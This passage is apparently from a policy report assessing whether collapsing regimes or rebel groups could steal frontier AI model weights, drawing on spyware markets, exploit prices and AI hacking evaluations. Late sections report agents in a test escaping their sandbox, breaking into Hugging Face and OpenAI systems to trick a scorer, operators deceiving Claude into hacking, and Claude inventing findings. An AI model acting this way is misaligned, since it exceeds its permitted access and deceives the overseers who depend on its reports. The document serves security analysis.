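At the time of the flight, the RSF's leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, was deputy head of Sudan's ruling council and, according to Inside Story, the country's richest man. He could have a plane met at the capital's airport without the usual procedures. A faction that still holds office is in a better position to buy spyware than one that has already broken with the state, because open rebels lack that kind of access and the spyware companies say they sell only to governments.

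#### Hiring the people

The United Arab Emirates hired people as well as buying software. In 2008 it set up a cyber surveillance agency recommended by Richard Clarke, a former American counterterrorism chief, whose consulting firm helped build it until 2010. Other contractors followed. Under Project Raven, former American intelligence officers looked for weaknesses in the Emirates' targets, wrote or acquired malware and helped Emirati staff run the operations. DeSombre and colleagues list the Emirates with the United States, China and North Korea among the countries suspected of operations that used zero-days.

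Project Raven is the best evidence that a state can hire a hacking force instead of developing its own, but it took years, and the Emirates were rich, stable and friendly with Washington. Former American officials couldn't legally have done the same work for Assad. Even in the Emirates, one of the Americans left after discovering that the project was spying on other Americans, and in 2021 three others agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle criminal charges. An operation against a Californian AI company would be even harder to staff with Americans. A collapsing regime would have to look for veterans of other countries' intelligence services, who may have fewer scruples but whose own governments would probably want to know what they were doing.

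### Why phone spyware is not enough

Weak governments have mostly bought tools for hacking phones. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025), an analysis of leaked Intellexa documents, explains how the company's Predator spyware works. The target opens a malicious link, which attacks the phone's web browser and installs the spyware. The operator can then read encrypted messages, copy stored passwords and turn on the microphone. If the target doesn't open the link, the infection fails, and a suspicious target can pass the link to experts who may identify the sender.

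Intellexa developed attacks that don't need a click, but several of them work best inside the customer's own country. Two require help from the target's phone company or internet provider, which can insert the attack into an ordinary browsing session. Another hides the attack in an advertisement aimed at the target's internet address, which the customer can get from domestic phone companies. A regime can order its own country's phone companies to help, but not one in San Francisco, so an engineer from that country would be much easier to reach while she was there visiting her parents.

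The spyware company sells only the phone infection, which, as with the rebels' phone spying, would at best help with the next step of the theft. NSO can sell the same attack in 45 countries because millions of people carry the same phone. Each AI company has its own internal network, so an attack on one has to be planned from scratch, and a supplier could not spread the cost over dozens of customers.

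A spyware supplier might also be able to watch what its customers do. Amnesty International describes a 2023 training video in which an Intellexa instructor connected to a customer's live system and browsed its records, with no sign that the customer had approved. The video showed a list of at least ten customer systems. A regime that used Intellexa's Predator spyware against an AI company's staff would therefore have to trust Intellexa as well as its own spies. NSO, another supplier, says its spyware can't target American phone numbers, which shows that some of these companies want to avoid trouble with Washington.

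Suppliers can also be robbed. The Intercept's story about Hacking Team rests on some 400 gigabytes of emails and documents that an intruder published in July 2015. A hacker calling himself Phineas Fisher claimed responsibility and said the job had taken about 100 hours. If that's true, one skilled person stole a fifth as much data as a 2-terabyte model contains, from a company whose business was hacking. That's a reason not to dismiss the threat from a hired individual, although Hacking Team was a small firm and its defences were probably much weaker than those of a leading AI company.

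### Prices against budgets

Exploits have become expensive. RAND used $500,000 as an example of what an attack on the Chrome browser might cost. In 2024 Crowdfense, a broker based in the Emirates, offered researchers up to $3 million for one. In 2025 another Emirati firm, Advanced Security Solutions, offered up to $20 million for a way to take over any smartphone with a text message. These are advertised maximums. A government might pay a broker more for exclusive use or less for shared use.

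| What is for sale | Price | Against RAND's budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits for flaws the maker has already fixed, rented or bought from criminals | A few hundred to a few thousand dollars | Within OC2's $10,000 |
| A way into one company's network, from a criminal broker | About $2,000 to more than $100,000 | Within OC3's $1 million |
| Hacking Team's software, as Sudan bought it in 2012 | €960,000, about $1.2 million | Slightly more than OC3's whole budget |
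| A zero-day attack on Chrome, 2024 | Up to $3 million | Three times OC3's budget |
| Intellexa's package for infecting ten phones at a time, from a leaked 2022 proposal | €8 million | Most of OC4's $10 million |
| A zero-day attack on any smartphone by text message, 2025 | Up to $20 million | Twice OC4's budget |

If an operation needed two zero-days at $3 million each to get through the two layers of security that RAND recommends at SL3, OC4's $10 million budget would have $4 million left, or $40,000 for each of its hundred people. A strong state can stay within that budget because it already has exploits to reuse. A failing regime would have to pay the market price, so the same theft would probably cost it considerably more than $10 million.

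Cheap hackers could be more useful to a poor buyer than they seem, since Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and Microsoft without any known use of zero-days. But DeSombre and colleagues found that open criminal forums are full of scammers and have almost no novel exploits. The good exploits are traded in closed forums that admit only trusted members. A rebel movement with cash but no criminal reputation would have trouble getting in.

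### Hiring someone for the whole job

A losing side could instead pay an existing hacking group to steal the weights and hand them over. DeSombre and colleagues describe Fxmsp, a gang that broke into companies, set up a way to get back in, and sold the access on criminal forums. According to American prosecutors, the Chinese contractor i-Soon charged its government customers $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into. But an email account is a much easier target than frontier weights, and i-Soon worked for its own government, which could protect it.

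A gang with the skill to steal weights from an AI company would have little reason to work for a losing side. It could earn millions by locking ordinary companies' computers and demanding a ransom, with less risk of becoming a priority for American intelligence. The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, in 2021 shut down their operation within about a week because of the pressure that followed.

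The gang might also cheat. A regime that paid in advance could not sue if it got nothing, while payment on delivery would leave the gang with all the risk of working for a customer that might fall within the year. Nothing would stop a gang that stole the weights from selling them to several buyers, including the regime's enemies. Governments that hire criminals usually discourage cheating by threatening people within their reach, but a regime that is losing control of its own territory can do little to a gang abroad.

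### Buying a copy second-hand

If somebody else had already stolen the weights, the losing side would only need to find a seller. The closest precedent is Libya, which bought nuclear technology from Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands. From 1997 Khan's network supplied centrifuges, parts, uranium and eventually drawings of a bomb. Libya reportedly paid around $100 million. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying thousands of centrifuge parts to Libya, and in December Muammar Gaddafi gave up the programme. Libya had built only small test installations and never produced a weapon.

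Khan's other customers, Iran and North Korea, had more engineers than Libya, and both eventually built working enrichment plants with the help of his technology. Using a stolen model demands less of a buyer than using centrifuges, but the buyer would still have to get the chips separately. Libya's experience suggests that having the money to buy a technology doesn't ensure that a buyer can use it.

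Libya's purchases also took six years, and a seller of stolen weights wouldn't have that long. If free models catch up with a stolen one in about four months, two months of secret negotiation would use up half its lead.

#### Who would sell?

Banerjee assumes that only countries racing to build the most advanced AI would buy stolen weights, which leaves out nearly every losing side. He also gives two reasons why a state that had stolen weights would keep quiet about them. AI companies would tighten their security once they learned of a theft, so the thief might get only one chance. A developer could also recognize its own model if someone offered it publicly, for example if the developer had trained it to respond to a secret phrase. The same method would work against a losing side that gave outsiders access to its copy.

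North Korea is the most plausible seller. It has capable hackers, needs cash and has little left to lose from sanctions. It also has a record of selling forbidden technology to troubled governments. American intelligence concluded that it helped Assad's Syria build a secret nuclear reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007. But North Korea isn't known to have stolen any frontier weights, and if it did, it might find them more valuable for its own hacking than for sale.

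Sellers of stolen digital goods also have trouble finding buyers. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers tried to auction hacking tools it had taken from America's National Security Agency. Almost nobody bid, partly because nobody could be sure what they would get. The group published many of the tools for free the following year, and within weeks North Korean hackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disabled computers around the world.

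A buyer could test the weights by asking the model questions, an easier check than the Shadow Brokers' bidders had. But a fraudster could offer a remote demonstration and secretly pass every question to the developer's paid service. To rule this out, the buyer would have to run the model on its own machines with no outside connection, so it would need the chips before the deal, and the seller would have to hand over the files before being paid. Weak groups are more likely to get state secrets that someone has published than ones they have to buy, as with the Shadow Brokers' tools. If a thief published the weights, though, the losing side's enemies would have them too.

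### Which services could do it

A foreign service would avoid most of these problems because it has its own hackers, and they couldn't easily cheat it. RAND doesn't say which states reach each grade, but to give some idea of scale, it notes that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and that a former FBI director implied China had more than 175,000 hackers. *After Mythos*, a policy paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues that most frontier companies remain vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals.

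Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's centrifuges, used five zero-days by DeSombre and colleagues' count. That puts both countries at or near OC5, but neither is likely to help someone steal from an American company. The likelier candidates are below, with OC levels inferred from their operations.

| State | Evidence of capacity | Inferred grade | Weaker friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | In 2023 its hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read American officials' email | OC5 | Myanmar's junta, among others |
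| Russia | In 2020 it hid a back door in SolarWinds software, which reached about 18,000 customers | OC5 | Assad's Syria, the military governments of the Sahel |
| Iran | Long campaigns of theft from universities and companies | OC4 | Hezbollah, the Houthis |
| North Korea | The $1.5 billion Bybit theft | OC4 | Past customers, including Syria |
| Cuba | Excellent human spies, little public record of hacking | Unclear | Venezuela under Maduro |

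Iran is a patron, but it is also one of the regimes that might need one. Its own troubles would leave it with fewer resources to spare for Hezbollah or the Houthis.

### What patrons have done for weaker allies

In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, outside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. They had parked a hired car next door with equipment in the boot for breaking into the organisation's Wi-Fi. The organisation was about to investigate a suspected chemical attack that had killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Douma days earlier, and its findings could embarrass Assad, Russia's ally.

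But the organisation was also examining the nerve agent used against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. Britain had blamed Russia for that attack, so the GRU had its own reason to be in The Hague, apart from Syria. The Dutch did not say which case the officers were after. Syria might have benefited from anything they stole, but no public evidence shows that it asked for the operation.

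Iran's Ministry of Intelligence seems to have worked more directly with a smaller partner. In June 2022 Microsoft reported that a Lebanon-based group it called Polonium had attacked or broken into more than 20 Israeli organisations in three months. Microsoft had moderate confidence that Polonium was coordinating with hackers linked to the Iranian ministry, partly because both groups had gone after some of the same victims. It suggested that the ministry might have given Polonium access to networks the ministry had already entered.

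If Microsoft is right, Iran broke into the networks and Polonium did some of the work once inside, against an enemy they shared. A rebel movement could take part in an operation beyond its own skills in the same way. But Polonium's targets included manufacturers and IT firms, which are easier to break into than an AI company's weight servers, and the arrangement probably benefited Iran at least as much as anyone in Lebanon.

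Cuban intelligence helped Venezuela's government stay in power by changing whom Venezuelan spies watched. According to documents that Reuters reported in 2019, agreements signed in 2008 let Cuba train Venezuelan intelligence agents and reorganise the military counterintelligence service, which turned from watching foreign rivals to watching Venezuela's own officers. The changes may well have saved Maduro from a coup, but they also made his service less suited to stealing from other countries. There is no public sign that Cuba stole technology for him.

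The Jerusalem Post reports a claim by the newsletter Africa Intelligence that RSF delegations met Israeli intelligence staff, most recently in February 2026. The claim doesn't include any help with hacking, so if true, it shows only that a warlord can get meetings with a very capable intelligence service.

### Whose theft would it be?

These cases cast doubt on whether an intelligence service would steal weights for an ally. Any service able to steal them from a leading AI company would already want them for its own state, which has more uses for them and more chips to run them on, so the ally's request would hardly change its reasoning.

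Suppose, for illustration, that a stolen frontier model is worth $1 billion to a great power and that an attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success. The attempt is then worth $300 million before subtracting the expense and the risk of retaliation. If a desperate ally offers $20 million for a copy on delivery, that value rises to $306 million. The offer changes the decision only if the great power values the expense and risk together at between $300 million and $306 million. An offer of something it badly wanted, such as a naval base, would matter more, but a government about to fall can't guarantee that the great power would keep the base for long.

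RAND notes that even the most advanced states rarely run OC5 operations, and that most of the strongest hacking groups stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. So a patron is unlikely to start such an operation as a favour to an ally. By the time the ally asks, the patron may already have the weights or be well on the way to getting them, and would only have to decide whether to share them.

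Sharing weights is in one sense easier than sharing weapons, because the patron keeps its own copy. But it can't take back the copy it gives away, which is a risk if the ally is collapsing. A regime with a 10 per cent chance of falling each month will probably be gone within a year, and its computers will pass to new owners who might be friendly with Washington. Once the developer learned of the theft, it could close the route the patron had used and perhaps find others that the patron was still using.

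Patrons often withhold their best technology, as the Soviet Union did in 1959 when it broke a promise to give China a sample atomic bomb. A patron that stole a model could keep the weights and run the model on its own servers, letting the ally send it questions as an AI company's customers do. The ally would get most of the military benefit, and the patron could monitor its use and cut off access. For many purposes, a patron such as China could instead point its ally to Chinese open-weight models without giving away any secrets.

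### What an ally could add

A patron's strongest reason to involve a weaker ally is that the ally has something the patron lacks, most obviously someone to take the blame. Microsoft thought Iran was probably using outside groups to make its own role easier to deny. A great power that feared American retaliation might want the world to think a rebel movement had stolen the weights, especially if the movement was happy to claim credit.

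But few people would believe that a rebel movement had stolen weights from an AI company at SL3 by itself, and a patron can pose as another group without its consent. In 2019 British and American agencies reported that Turla, a Russian hacking group, had taken over an Iranian group's tools and servers and used them for its own spying. Victims who traced the attacks could easily have blamed Iran. This tactic gives a patron much of the deniability it wants, without a partner who might reveal its role.

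An ally with access to the right employee would be harder to replace. A regime may know an engineer's family, or a movement may have a supporter on the team that handles the weights. East Germany regularly passed what its agents stole to the Soviet Union. One of them, Rainer Rupp, worked at NATO's headquarters and supplied documents that would have been extremely valuable to Moscow in a war. East Germany, the weaker ally, found and ran him, but the Soviet Union had the most use for what he stole.

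A contact in the AI industry would matter more to Russia than to China, which can probably reach more people there than any small ally could. A losing side with such a contact could also negotiate a better deal than one that offered only money, because it could ask for the promise of a copy of the weights before naming the person. It would then have to rely on its patron to keep that promise.

If a government held a server with frontier weights on it, an ally's specialists could also work on the machine directly, with equipment and experience that the government's own people lacked. In 2011 the Financial Times reported that Pakistan had let Chinese engineers examine the wreckage of a secret American helicopter that had crashed in the raid that killed Osama bin Laden. Pakistan and China denied it.

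A seized server would be much like that helicopter, and the physical attack on confidential computing described in 2025 needs this kind of access. In such a case, the weaker side could be the reason the theft happened. But no government now close to collapse is known to have a frontier model's weights on its soil. United Nations experts and American lawmakers have accused the Emirates of arming the RSF, which the Emirates deny, and the planned Abu Dhabi campus may soon hold frontier weights. If the Emirati government wanted to help Hemedti with AI, it could let him use a model it already had permission to run. That would put its relations with Washington at far less risk than copying the weights for him.

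## Does AI that can hack give weak groups the capacity they lack?

An AI model might now give a losing side with no patron some of the hacking skill it lacks. RAND's experts scored the attack vectors in 2024, when even the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Two years later, a model took over a small simulated company network on its own. RAND's scores for weaker attackers therefore look out of date for attacks that depend on technical skill, but less so for those that depend on spies, soldiers or state powers.

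### How well AI models hack in tests

In AISI's simpler tests, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in one system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete an expert-level task of this kind before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded at such tasks 73 per cent of the time.

Real attacks string many such steps together, so AISI also built simulated networks. One, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers in four sections, and taking it over requires 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

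In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to take over a second network, focused on industrial equipment. According to Epoch AI, AISI had found by July that two later models, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could consistently take over a simulated company network.

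To measure the pace, AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its simpler tasks, then finds the task length that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, or almost tripling each year. In February 2026 it estimated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, an almost sixfold rise each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by the AI safety firm Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals and found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024.

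These rates are less precise than they look. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them, so the tests can't measure the limits of those models' abilities. AISI also caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, so the results understate what an attacker willing to spend more could achieve.

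A weak group is more likely to use an open-weight model than Mythos. In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models on hacking, depending on the kind of test. On 70 of the simpler tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best model at hacking even when it was released.

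AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has so few networks. But stealing model weights would take a long chain of steps, so the larger gap in those results is probably more relevant. AISI's comparison also came too early to show whether free models can match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Money is hardly an obstacle. A full run at the network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A group could give 1,200 copies of GLM-5.2 enough tokens for a full run each for about $55,000, well within an OC3 budget.

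### Tests without defenders

AISI's test networks lack active defenders and the usual defensive software, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has access to the network. AISI can't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, which a thief would face at a leading AI company.

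Missing defenders matter so much because one of AI's main advantages is that it can easily retry. An attacker who succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts, as Mythos Preview did at first, would almost certainly succeed at least once in ten attempts if nobody noticed the failures (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97). If each failure had a 90 per cent chance of alerting defenders who then shut the attacker out, the chance of ever succeeding would be about 32 per cent, even with unlimited attempts (0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32).

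The simulated attacks are also short. A hundred people working for a year put in roughly 180,000 hours, about 9,000 times as long as AISI estimates an expert would need for The Last Ones. This comparison overstates the gap, because much of the year's work consists of shorter tasks that AI agents (models that carry out a series of actions on their own) could do in parallel. Even so, AISI's two networks don't come close to testing an operation of that size.

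### What attackers have done with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described how a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them. Its operators got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences.

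People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude did most of the rest. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported scepticism about that figure. Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything.

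GTG-1002 was well resourced before it used AI. Its campaign therefore shows how much more a strong state's staff can do with AI, but it is weaker evidence of what AI can do for a group without such staff.

Other cases involve much weaker attackers. In 2025 a cybercriminal used Claude Code in an extortion scheme against at least 17 organisations, including some in government and the emergency services, according to Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime*. The criminal threatened to publish personal data and demanded six-figure ransoms from some victims.

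Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a single French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. The hacktivist used Claude to write an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and it worked on at least four sites. The same person took about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions, from a campaign platform. The operation ran for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a paid AI model.

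A second operation, based in the Chinese city of Changsha, included two undergraduates. It targeted about 50 organisations and took citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. The group also had Claude search network equipment for unknown flaws around the clock, and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. Some of the material it collected matched the interests of state intelligence, so the group may not have been working only for itself.

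The Changsha case is the best evidence that one of RAND's scores is out of date. The experts gave OC3 attackers only a 2 for having zero-days at scale, compared with a 4 for OC4, but a small group that included two students now seems to have found a steady supply of zero-days, if its findings hold up.

AI can save hackers a lot of time. In one case, criminals using it went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic suspects they have links to ShinyHunters, an extortion gang. In another case, they took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, which is over half the size of a 2-terabyte model.

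#### Easy targets and a hard one

Most of these attackers could pick whichever victims turned out to be easy, as Lebanese Cedar did by targeting unpatched servers. By contrast, a Russian-speaking criminal's stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The attacker tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over its API keys, then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. Anthropic says the attacker tried more than a dozen routes to the model and all of them failed.

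That is Anthropic's account of its own defences, and the attacker wanted to use the model rather than copy its weights. Even so, the group that used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview in April got further than an attacker with AI agents and a list of 30 companies.

Governments and armed groups under pressure have mostly used AI for things other than hacking. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a consultant in Bamako who, in Anthropic's assessment, worked with Mali's state intelligence service. He built a system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards, with Claude doing the engineering. In northern Yemen, a cell used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance and control code for rockets and missiles, and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. The Houthis control much of northern Yemen,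 but that alone doesn't show that the cell was theirs.

Both cases suggest that AI can help with the shortage of engineers that troubled Assad's government. But in Mali that help went into watching the regime's own citizens, which is what Assad's spies were doing when his government fell. A regime that gets engineering work from AI may do more of what it was already doing.

Anthropic's cases are limited evidence because the company sees only what people do with Claude, and it describes these cases as its most notable, not typical ones. It tries to judge how much harm AI added, but it can't observe the same attack without AI. Anthropic has also studied 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration, the ability to organise AI tools into an operation, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones, and technical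 skill no longer does. If that's right, a losing side needs a few good organisers more than a hundred hackers, although those organisers may be as likely to emigrate as anyone else.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, without the safeguards it uses in its public products. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and the agents looked for ways to cheat. They escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and guessed that Hugging Face might hold useful material. They got in using login details that its users had accidentally exposed and flaws that the agents found themselves.

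Epoch AI counts at least three previously unknown flaws across the two companies' systems. Once the agents could run their own commands on one Hugging Face machine, they gained administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They downloaded some private data and four private code repositories.

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents traded tips on an improvised message board and 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

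The attack is stronger evidence than GTG-1002 that a long hacking operation can run without people directing it. The agents found new flaws, combined them, shared what they learned and kept going for days, work that would take several kinds of specialist in an OC4 operation. OpenAI concludes that companies should stop assuming that sophisticated operations need continuous human direction. The persistence that Rob Joyce said attackers need also took less human effort, because the main model rarely gave up on a task.

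#### Why it wasn't a theft of weights

The agents were looking for help with a test, and OpenAI does not list any model's weights among the things they took. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models. Anyone can download most of the well-known models on the site, so stealing them would be pointless.

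Stealing frontier weights would also pose problems the agents never faced. One of the larger files they took was 731 megabytes, and a 2-terabyte model is about 2,700 times as large. The agents also did not have to get past SL3's limits on copying weights or hardware that restricts outgoing traffic.

A losing side could not easily repeat the attack either. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol for only about 5 per cent, according to Greenblatt. OpenAI supplied the computers, the large token budgets and the starting point inside its own network.

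The agents' activity inside OpenAI is more worrying for anyone guarding weights. On 19 July, separately from the Hugging Face attack, some of them gained administrator control of part of the company's research systems. An AI model that worked inside a lab for an outsider would count as an insider, because the lab would already have given it access. The lab's limits on who can copy weights would then have to cover its models as well as its staff.

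OpenAI was also slow to see what was happening. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity from the test, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop it. In early July the company found that agents had taken over an internal software server. It shut the server down, fixed the flaw and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were on the internet a day later, and OpenAI did not make the connection to Hugging Face until 20 July. That delay was long enough to move a compressed 2-terabyte model several times over a 10-megabit link. A company presumably watches the servers that hold its weights more closely than its test environments, but if it doesn't, thieves could finish copying a model before anyone notices.

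### Which parts of an OC4 operation can AI replace?

An OC4 operation needs a hundred people, a year, infrastructure and state backing, and AI can replace some of these much better than others. The judgements in this table are inferences from the tests and cases above.

| Part of an OC4 operation | What AI can supply | What the group still has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers and malware writers | Most of the routine work | A few people to organise and check it |
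| Zero-days | A growing supply | Flaws in the systems that a particular lab uses |
| Analysts | Fast reading of stolen files in any language | Knowledge of how the lab stores its weights |
| A year of work | Some stages in hours instead of weeks | Time to recruit people and copy the files |
| Attack infrastructure | Help with setting up servers and web addresses | Access to other networks, built up over years |
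| Legal cover | Nothing | A state that won't arrest or extradite the hackers |
| Intercepted communications | Help with sorting them | Phone companies or cables to tap |
| Human agents | Help with writing to possible recruits | Someone whom the recruit will trust |
| Physical access | Almost nothing | People who can get into the building |

Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 per cent covers only the tactical work of hacking, so AI would cut the number of people needed by less than that. If 60 people in an operation of a hundred were hackers and AI did 85 per cent of their work, the operation would still need 49 people, nine of them hackers. It would shrink to between 10 and 20 people, close to OC3's ten, only if AI did 80 to 90 per cent of everyone's work.

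A failing regime may still have some of those 40. It often loses its engineers before it loses its secret police, its control of the phone companies or its power to protect its hackers at home, so AI supplies skills that a declining state lacks. Rebels lack those skills and the other capacities too. But a regime can tap phones only within its borders, and most of its informers are there too. Iran probably gains the most, because it already has contacts abroad and working hackers who can direct the AI.

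RAND's scores give a rough idea of how much the technical help would improve a group's chances. In a hypothetical theft with three steps, two that depend on having many zero-days and one that depends on a wiretap, an OC3 group scores 2 on every step and has about a 3 per cent chance of success (0.3³ = 0.027). If AI raised the group to OC4's level on the two technical steps, its chance would be about 15 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 ≈ 0.15). That is more than five times higher, but less than half the 34 per cent chance that an OC4 operation would have.

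AI could help a losing side more by saving time than by reducing the number of people it needs. If AI cut the time needed for the theft from a year to four months, a regime with a 10 per cent chance of falling each month would have about a 66 per cent chance of still being in power when the theft was finished (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), up from 28 per cent. AI does seem to shorten the hacking stages by this much. But finding the right employee, or waiting for the few people with access to make a mistake, may take as long as before, and a limit on outgoing traffic slows an AI thief as much as a human one.

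AI therefore probably makes the most difference at the lower security levels. SL2 is meant to stop a lone professional with $10,000, and a lone hacktivist with stolen API keys now seems able to do work that used to take a team. At SL3, AI could help an OC3 group get through two layers of software, but the group would still have to get past the limits on copying the weights.

### Defenders have the better models

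But defenders get the strongest models first, through the developers' special access programmes. None of the hacking cases in Anthropic's September report involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. Epoch AI thinks the strongest models had probably mostly helped cybersecurity up to July, because people were reporting and fixing many more serious flaws than before. A losing side also lacks the model that would help it most with a theft, because that is the kind of model it is trying to steal.

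An AI company also has advantages over attackers when it searches its own systems for weaknesses. It can give a model the source code and let it search without worrying about alarms, while attackers have to work from outside and avoid detection. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI used its own models to search its critical systems for flaws.

The head start is less secure than it sounds. An attacker needs only one flaw that the company hasn't fixed, which could be in software it buys from others. The attacks that Anthropic caught succeeded with its ordinary models. Banning accounts doesn't always help. The hacktivist switched between stolen keys, and the surveillance system in Mali ran on local models that Anthropic couldn't turn off.

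The restrictions sometimes hinder defenders too. When Hugging Face began investigating the break-in, frontier models' safeguards blocked its attempts to analyze malware with them. It used GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). AI had already helped the company detect the attack, so defenders that prepare in advance can benefit from AI.

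AI strengthens the most capable attackers too. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known state hacking team, used AI to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild it until they no longer did. Companies that improve their defences against states will also make theft harder for rebels. OC4, the level of a leading state's ordinary hacking operations, may therefore become harder to reach.

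### What would show that an OC3 group can work at OC4?

The most useful evidence would come from a controlled test. AISI plans to build networks with monitoring and live responses to attacks. A tester could take several ten-person teams, each with less than $1 million, give half of them AI models that anyone can buy or download, and have every team attack a simulated SL3 company defended by people. If the teams with AI succeeded about as often as a hundred professionals given a year, and the teams without it did not, the difference would be due to the AI. Without the comparison teams, a success might only show that the testers had hired unusually good hackers.

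Outside a test, the clearest sign that AI had given weak groups this capacity would be a small group with no state help breaking into a well-defended company and copying terabytes before anyone noticed. The group would have to have chosen the company in advance, and not because it was easy to break into. Independent investigators would have to confirm how the group got in, because attackers exaggerate and companies play down their mistakes. It would also have to happen more than once, since Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia in 2022, before tools like these existed. Even if a rebel movement published a frontier model's weights, that would not prove it had stolen them by hacking, because an employee or a foreign intelligence service could have given it the files.
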